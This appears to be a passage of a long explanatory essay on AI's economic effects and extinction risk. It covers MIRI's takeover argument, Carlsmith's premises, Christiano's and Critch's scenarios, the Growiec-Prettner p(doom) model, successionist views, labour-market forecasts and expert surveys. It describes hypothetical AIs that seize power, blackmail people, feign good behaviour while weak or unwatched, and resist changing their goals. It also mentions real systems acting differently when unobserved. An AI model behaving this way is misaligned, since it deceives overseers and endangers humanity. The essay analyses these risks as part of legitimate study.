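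Before full automation, an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of electricity. Full automation removes this protection, but it doesn't give AI a reason to kill anyone, just as installing self-service tills doesn't give a shop a reason to harm its cashiers. People who predict extinction therefore need a further argument about what AI would try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

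### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their book is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking. They argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will probably have goals nobody intended, and that pursuing almost any such goal would lead it to destroy humanity.

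AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's reason for expecting AI to have the wrong goals. Developers start with billions of random numbers, which an automatic process adjusts slightly, billions of times, until the AI gives good answers. The developers don't write goals into the AI, and though they can check its answers, they know very little about what produces them.

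Evolution worked similarly. People who liked sweet food got more calories and had more children, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories. New technology turned a small gap between what people liked and what kept them healthy into a large one. Soares made the same point on the Clearer Thinking podcast, using Oreos and Doritos. An AI that learned to win people's approval might likewise discover that drugging them works better than helping them, once it had enough power to do so.

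Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what an AI's goals would be, but they think it hardly matters, because energy, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would prove fewer of them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case from 2025, adds that people might build a rival superintelligence, which would give the AI a good reason to get rid of them first. Even an AI that ignored people could kill them by accident if its factories heated the planet until nothing could live there, just as people have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest without wishing them harm.

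MIRI also expects people to lose any conflict with AI. It compares the AI to a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, and so do almost 200 years of thinking every week. Experiments would still take time, but these scientists could plan them better and work with microbes or tiny machines that give quick results. An AI without robots could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it.

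Finally, humanity might get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an AI too weak to take over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could succeed. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. If the first superintelligence had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively, and they want an international ban on building superintelligence.

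To be that confident, you have to be nearly sure of every step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits a similar argument into six premises, with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these come to about 5% by 2070, though Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. One of the 40% premises is that aligned AI would be much harder to build than misaligned AI that people would still want to use. MIRI treats this as close to certain.

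### Why the end of labour matters

Comparative advantage wouldn't protect a translator who earned $1 an hour but needed $2 an hour for food and shelter. An AI that controlled the land and energy would lose a dollar an hour by keeping the translator alive.

MIRI uses horses to make the same objection. Trade is the best option only when neither side would gain more by taking what the other has. After the car arrived, people turned many horses into glue instead of continuing to employ them at lower wages. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* makes the general point that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than humans.

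Horses didn't die out, though, because some people are fond of them, so the comparison leaves open whether AI would care about people at least a little. It also assumes that AI, not people, would control the land. People who do no useful work can keep living indefinitely where other people make the rules, as pensioners do now.

Full automation might also affect when a takeover happens. A misaligned AI that still needed people to run the power stations would have good reason to cooperate, perhaps for decades, and people could easily take that cooperation as proof that it was safe.

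### Extinction through competition

Some earlier scenarios don't need an AI that plans to remove anyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would be much better at reaching goals people can measure than goals they can't. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, for example, which is easier than making people safe. Companies would use it to raise profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors would receive convincing reports that all was well. In a second part, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them get it. A war or a large cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

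In 2021, Critch described a scenario with a more physical ending. Companies automate their management first and then everything else. The most automated ones grow fastest and trade more and more with each other. Mines and robot factories, for example, supply each other. Critch calls the result a production web. People can't tell whether it still serves them and can't stop it. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, because machines don't need them.

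Kulveit and colleagues later developed many of these ideas in their account of gradual disempowerment. In Critch's version, the shareholders also need breathable air. If they still controlled the companies, they could agree to protect it, much as countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The story ends in extinction only if the owners have already lost control, or if no government can make all the companies obey the same limits.

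### A decision tree for extinction

Researchers often call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four probabilities:

- $p_1$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
- $p_2$ is the chance that AI then takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
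- $p_3$ is the chance that an AI that has taken over is misaligned from the start.
- $p_4$ is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned is not corrigible.

Corrigibility is used here in an unusual sense, to mean an AI's ability to correct its own goals when it learns something new, without corrupting them. The AI needs this ability because nobody can correct it after a takeover. Otherwise, it might begin with a good plan for human flourishing and refuse to change it when the plan turned out to be poisoning people.

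Disaster can come by either of the last two routes, so

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI doesn't arrive | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| It arrives but doesn't take over | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| It takes over and is misaligned | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 8% |
| It takes over, starts well and goes wrong later | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 | 8% |
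| It takes over and everything goes well | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 24% |

The chance of doom is 8% plus 8%, or 16%. Halving the risk of initial misalignment would reduce it only to 13%, because some AI systems that started well would still go wrong. Halving the chance of a takeover would reduce it to 8%.

The formula is most useful for showing where people disagree. Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI is coming but gives a takeover only a 30% chance gets almost the same answer, with $p_3$ at 0.3 and $p_4$ at 0.5. Growiec and Prettner match combinations like these to the published estimates of well-known people, but they chose the four separate numbers themselves, as illustrations.

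Growiec and Prettner use "doom" to mean either extinction or permanent disempowerment, but when they calculate how bad it would be, they treat it as everyone's death.

### Five ways the AI could fail

| What goes wrong | Example | When people die |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doesn't care about people | It turns all energy and materials into paper clips | Immediately |
| Its goal leaves out something people need | It provides food but not oxygen | Immediately, or once technology lets it provide one without the other |
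| Its goal includes something deadly | It counts a lethal new drug as a benefit because the drug causes bliss | When the drug appears |
| It ignores the side effects of growth | Pollution builds up, or new weapons make war more dangerous | At an unpredictable time |
| It stops working | It rewires itself to register perfect success whatever happens | Perhaps never, if people can rebuild without it |

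An AI with too narrow a goal could kill everyone even if it planned carefully. Providing people with oxygen uses resources, so if the goal doesn't include it, the best plan is to provide none, and a more capable AI would find that plan sooner.

Side effects can kill people even if the danger grows very slowly. In one version of the model, the yearly risk of extinction rises in step with the logarithm of consumption, and the average time that humanity survives is

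$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly growth raises the risk. If the economy grows by 30% a year and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by only 0.03 percentage points a year. Humanity would still last only about 72 years on average. Growiec and Prettner include damage to people's minds among the side effects, such as a loss of purpose, so this failure could also mean that people survive without much to live for.

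### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover. With a takeover, either it grows by 30% a year or everyone dies. The planner values next year's welfare 3% less than this year's.

The decision depends mostly on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. The model measures the value of consuming an amount $C$ as

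$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

where $C$ is a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and a higher $\theta$ means that extra wealth loses its value faster. When $\theta$ is 1.5, the value can get close to 2 but never reach it. Someone who consumes 100 times the minimum already gets 1.8, so even limitless riches could add only another 0.2, and dying would cost the whole 1.8. When $\theta$ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and enough growth can make up for a large risk of death.

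Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which fits most estimates of how people treat risks to their own income. At that value, the planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If growth steadily raised the risk, as in the example with side effects, the planner should never build it.

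These limits seem too strict because of how the model measures today's wealth. The published results fit the model only if it assumes that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. That ratio seems to come from dividing American consumption in dollars by a minimum of one dollar a year. The last column below repeats the calculation with a minimum of $1,000 a year.

| $\theta$ | Is there a ceiling? | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a $1,000 minimum |
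|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% | 9% |
| 1 | No | 45% | 68% |
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certain death | Anything short of certain death |

With the higher minimum, the planner could also accept certain extinction after 81 years instead of 196. But the ceiling still matters more than anything else in the table, and the planner would still reject the gamble in the worked example. The 16% chance of doom in that example takes into account futures in which AI never arrives or never takes over. If AI does take over, the chance is 40%.

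If nobody can stop the AI from being built, the planner can still give up consumption to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner find that even with no ceiling on utility, where $\theta$ is 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption permanently. With a $1,000 minimum, the figure is 75%. A sacrifice of 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years. Giving up seven eighths of it is therefore like waiting seven years to get rich. If $p_3$ and $p_4$ were each only 1%, the planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption to remove the risk.

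Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, which Growiec and Prettner call a colossal underinvestment. They are probably right that it should be much higher. But their figures are for eliminating the risk, which nobody knows how to do. How much to spend in practice depends on how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk, and the model doesn't cover that.

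### Why companies might build it anyway

No such planner exists, and the companies that do decide would bear only part of the losses from a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies that would both be ruined if either one's AI went wrong. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of going well, but failure would cost each company $100 billion. The company deploying the AI breaks even if success is worth about $22 billion. Counting the other company's losses raises that to about $33 billion, which still excludes losses to everyone who owns neither company.

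Competition can make a company pursue AGI even if it expects winning the race to leave it worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that this happens once there are enough competitors, and that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts money from safety to speed. Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of AI companies may be unusually willing to gamble.

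Fear of extinction might do little to help prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that people who think humanity may soon die out care less about the distant future, and so have less reason to invest in protecting it.

### Whether only a takeover brings fast growth or extinction

Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Running companies, governments and armies is work too, and if people keep doing it, they slow down everything else.

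But people can let AI make decisions quickly without giving up the power to overrule it. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive even though it doesn't approve every purchase. An economy that could grow by 30% a year would still grow by about 27.5% if it stopped for one month each year so that people could review what the AI was doing. However, a rival that skipped the review would be more than twice as large after 50 years. So fast growth doesn't strictly require an AI takeover, but a race may make one hard to avoid.

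A takeover wouldn't guarantee explosive growth either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the research on growth and notes that AI's effect depends on bottlenecks and on how easily machines can replace other inputs. Limited energy or slow experiments could still constrain growth in an economy without people.

A takeover would be less attractive if people could have fast growth and keep control. If the economy grew by 10% a year without a takeover, the highest acceptable risk for a planner with $\theta = 1$ would fall from 45% to 32% on the published figures. With $\theta = 1.5$, it would fall from 0.28% to about 0.1%.

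The tree also assigns zero probability to AI causing extinction without taking over. That is clearly too optimistic, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make terrible weapons. An obedient AI with no goals of its own could help a terrorist design a virus. Nielsen worries that people dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

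In the worked example, AI arrives without taking over in 40% of cases. If one in twenty of those ended in extinction through misuse or accident, the total chance of doom would rise from 16% to 18%. AI could also make other disasters less likely, for instance by speeding up vaccine design. Growiec and Prettner say they don't know which effect would be larger.

### People who would welcome successors

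A few thinkers agree that AI will replace humanity but don't regard this as a tragedy. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He later predicted that people would live comfortably for a while on taxes paid by robot companies, and argued that humanity should help these machines and step aside when people had nothing left to contribute.

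Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. He thinks people could choose to be proud of their successors, as parents are of their children.

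The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with our distant human descendants, who would also take over the world from the people before them and whose values we might also find shocking. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of change, and asks why it should matter so much what our descendants are made of. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the successors are copies of human minds running on computers, so they are much more like us than other kinds of AI might be.

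Growiec and Prettner's model can't represent these views because it counts only human consumption. It assigns zero value to a future with a trillion happy digital minds and no people, which seems like a mistake if such minds could have good lives.

The comparison with children has a serious weakness, though, because children usually take over after their parents die of old age. If AI killed eight billion people, or took what they needed to live, it would wrong them however good its own future was. A gradual succession, in which people lived out their lives and chose to have fewer children, would avoid this objection, but Sutton's argument from power gives no reason to expect AI to wait for this.

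The AIs that replace humanity might also not be worthy successors. Human descendants with strange customs would presumably still feel pleasure and love their friends, but an AI that covered the galaxy with paper clips might feel nothing at all, in which case the universe would contain no good lives. Anyone who wants worthy successors therefore has to solve much of the alignment problem first. Even if replacement is inevitable, people can reasonably try to delay it.

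### Why capable AI might leave people alive

Optimists don't have to show that AI would share every human value. Carlsmith argued in a later essay that AI with quite alien motives could still be safe if it reliably refused to do certain things, such as seizing power. Many people have peculiar goals but would never kill for them. An AI could also have limited goals, such as finishing a bridge, and so gain little from controlling the planet.

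Evolution may be a poor guide to whether training can produce this kind of restraint, because it had no foresight and involved no check on what people wanted. Developers can test an AI in thousands of invented situations, look for bad motives and retrain it. This is more like dog breeding, which has produced animals that rarely attack their owners, even when they could. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, and that nothing an AI does before the catastrophe would count against their theory.

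This is a strong reply to anyone who is 90% sure of extinction, but it offers less reassurance, because breeders have never worked with dogs that were smarter than them and knew when they were being tested. Some AI systems have already behaved differently when they believed nobody was watching.

Trade gives people some protection too. People often remark that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because we can't communicate with them, not because they have nothing to offer. Ants could clean narrow pipes or keep other insects off crops, and we would gladly give them sugar in return if we could explain the job. People can talk to AI and make agreements with it, but that wouldn't help anyone in the translator's position.

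For humanity to survive in the long run, AI would have to care about people, though perhaps not very much. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space might leave the whole planet to humanity and give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI is unlikely to care about people even that much. The early years could be more dangerous still, because the machines, mines and power stations would all be on Earth, and leaving room for people would mean giving up much more than a billionth of the AI's resources.

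## How close full automation is and what people expect from it

All these views are about machines that can do every job. No machine could do that in late 2026, but AI was improving very quickly at work that people do on computers. Experts disagree by decades about when it might be able to do everything else.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model scored 41.3%, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

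METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The longest of these time horizons was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours and doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. At that pace it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in just under two years.

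But these are mostly software tasks, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest such horizon at 1.5 hours in April 2026, and a new Anthropic model raised it to just over three hours in May.

Neither measure covers physical work, and more than a third of American workers have jobs outside offices and the professions, for example in construction, kitchens or transport. Full automation needs robots that can do all of this work cheaply and reliably, and it isn't clear how soon they will exist. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house, though they expected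 machines to manage most of the survey's 39 tasks within ten years.

### What employment and wages show

AI's effect on jobs has been much less dramatic. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the evidence. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory also found no occupation in the US government's database in which Claude handled every task.

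In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The five-year period ends in 2030, so the prediction could still come true, although the unemployment figures showed no sign of such a rise by mid-2026.

Some evidence suggests that young people are already finding it harder to get hired. Anthropic (2026) noted in June that employment had grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that includes an American study, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else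 may have caused it.

McCrory's figures could miss part of this effect. Unemployment statistics usually classify people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

It would be surprising if AI had already had a large effect on the whole economy, because people still use it for so little of their work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. That comes to about 1.4% of all work.

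Economists expect little change in the near future. Pulsenomics' *Labor Market Outlook Survey* covers more than 100 economists and labour-market analysts. In mid-2026 they forecast, on average, that unemployment would be 4.38% in June 2027, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Of those surveyed, 52% thought AI would be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, and 35% expected it to add jobs.

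Many people are more worried about what comes later. In July 2026, a group of economists and technology leaders jointly warned governments, companies and the public to prepare for AI's effects on the economy, including "large-scale job displacement" (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). The warning is compatible with McCrory's finding, which was about the labour market so far.

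### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 to show how different beliefs about AI lead to different economic forecasts. They treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. AI can take over a task completely or help a worker do it faster, and new tasks for people sometimes appear. Only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales, office and professional work, are directly exposed. Workers who lose these jobs need time to find others, mostly in the rest of the economy.

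Most of the effect on productivity comes from four numbers:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx s \times m \times d \times a$$

Here $s$ is labour's share of income before AI, $m$ is the fraction of people's work that AI can affect, $d$ is how much of that work people use AI for, and $a$ is the gain on each task, as a natural logarithm. In the extreme scenario these are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives about 14%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. GDP rises by much more, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital.

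| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
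| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, because 45% of the larger economy is about as much as 60% of the smaller one. Capital owners get the whole gain. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up for what cognitive workers lose.

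Even this scenario is far from full automation. People still do about half of today's cognitive work and all the physical work. Builders and carers earn a third more because they have become scarce, an advantage they would lose under full automation. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

The outcomes of the scenarios also depend on how quickly people can build chips, power stations and other capital. In the extreme scenario, average pay ends up 9% lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, and 30% higher if it responds without limit.

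Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can be ruled out yet, since they barely differ before 2027. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the paper, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that can improve itself. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft saw that scenario as more of a thought experiment. But more than one also thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, that speedup adds less than 1% to productivity even in the extreme scenario.

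### What American adults expect by 2030

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks "as well as a skilled professional", even if nobody used it for them. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business without employees, and 39% expected that by then it would make a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Another 40% said it would never make one.

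The median respondent thought that people would use AI for only 40% of the tasks it could do, and that a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation. The usual job search takes about three months.

Entering people's answers into the model gives a median result close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. Nobody asked respondents about GDP, so this isn't quite a public forecast of it. The result also reflects only the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. About 10% of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

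### What economists expect if AI gets much better

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate) and 401 members of the public. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots as cheap and reliable as people are today can help in any home or factory in the world. Machines in this scenario come close to being able to do all work, though firms might not yet use them.

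Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match, so these figures aren't quite probabilities that every detail comes true. The table gives median forecasts for the United States in 2050.

| | Recent figure | Economists overall | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, if AI progress is rapid |
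|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The economists' forecasts start from a lower labour share than the Anthropic scenarios, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, economists expect only 3.5% growth two decades after machines surpass people at most tasks, while the extreme Anthropic scenario has 15% growth with AI doing less than a third of the work.

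The economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect so little by 2050, since AI could do much of the work of installing AI.

The typical household gains in every forecast, though the rich gain more. If AI progress is rapid, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, but a lower income for the median household. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The economists' combined answers give roughly a one in seven chance that, after rapid progress, fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050.

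Retraining is popular with both economists and the public, but they disagree on other policies. Among the public, 57% supported a government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of economists, and 48% supported a basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 37% of economists.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists' long-run forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, better scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index won't be enough to settle the disagreement.

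### Why AI researchers give two very different dates

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

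A 69-year gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task, they should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that full automation of labour also requires firms to use the machines. But that shouldn't explain the gap, because the survey told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

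Grace and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have ignored this instruction, or thought more about physical work when they read the word "occupation", but they don't know whether either explanation is right. The occupation group had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how much each job involves. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

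Small changes to a question can move the predicted date of full automation by many years. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines researchers' survey answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming possible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers disagree widely, though, with a quarter of them putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

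These answers are also three years old, and such forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for all occupations 48 years closer.

Newer forecasts are mostly about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means something less than full automation. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that this existed before 2100. If it happened, experts expected it around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting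 and Scenario Analysis*, though their definitions of AGI vary.

An AI could meet the Institute's definition of AGI without being able to unload a dishwasher, and it would replace few workers if it cost five times as much as a person. Full automation would therefore probably come later than AGI in this sense, unless AGI quickly solved robotics and made itself cheaper.

### What people expect for humanity

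Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. The question set no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expect everyone to die.

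Audience members at a public Harvard event about AI and extinction answered a slightly changed version of the same question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so this is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

About 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from AI that surpasses people were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists, however, gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. More than half of all respondents thought worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

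The public is less hopeful than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 42% of the public did. The public also expects slower progress, so its pessimism doesn't come from expecting more powerful AI.

### How good past forecasts have been

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026.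 It reached 94% by September.

In another example, the median expert in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It was already above three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

AI has improved faster than most people predicted, which is a good reason to suspect that expert dates for AGI are too late. It is a weaker reason to expect mass unemployment soon, because forecasts of job losses have so far not erred in the same direction. Unemployment has hardly changed despite AI's progress, so an accurate forecast of what AI can do isn't enough to predict how employers will use it.

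Forecasters have raised their estimates of how important AI will be. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9, and the experts' from 7.9 to 8.1.

### How to tell whether labour is losing its value

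The unemployment rate could stay low even if AI sharply reduced pay. Korinek and colleagues model two variants of their extreme scenario. If pay adjusts very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, but those who still have jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI. If pay adjusts immediately, only 2.6% are unemployed, but cognitive pay is 42% lower. Some people would also give up looking for work, and the official unemployment rate leaves them out. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job is a better guide, because it counts these people as not working and is less affected by an ageing population.

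A falling labour share isn't enough evidence either, since pay can rise at the same time. Pay in the jobs machines can't yet do is more useful evidence. If workers are only moving between occupations, employers in the growing ones have to compete for them, and pay there rises, as it does in all three Anthropic scenarios. If labour as a whole is losing its value, pay should fall in nearly every occupation, including construction and care, even while the economy grows quickly. The fast growth would distinguish this from an ordinary recession, which can also reduce pay almost everywhere.

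Researchers could get an earlier warning by tracking how long people who lose their jobs take to find new work and how much less it pays. They could also measure how much newly created work goes to people. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for workers roughly kept up with automation between 1947 and 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks over the next 30 years. If that proportion fell towards zero, machines would be doing the new work as well as the old.

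Even a fall in pay across the whole economy could be temporary. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, pay began to recover once there was enough new capital. The clearest sign that labour had lost its value would be pay staying low while the number of machines kept growing.

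## Whether AI systems would obey people and respect their property

People without wages would have to live on what they own, or on what owners and governments give them. Every hopeful view therefore depends on AI that obeys people, or at least leaves their property alone. Either can exist without the other, since an AI could obey its company by helping it rob everyone else, or pursue strange goals of its own while still paying rent to human landlords.

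### The dispute over owning galaxies

After Trammell and Patel published their essay, Patel worried publicly about the heirs of today's billionaires owning galaxies. Several people who study AI risk thought this was the wrong worry, and Zvi collected their objections. Yudkowsky compared showing a legal title to a superintelligence with writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that ownership had not survived changes of this size in the past. Kulveit mocked people who accept that their labour may not always be valuable but believe that their shares in AI companies will be.

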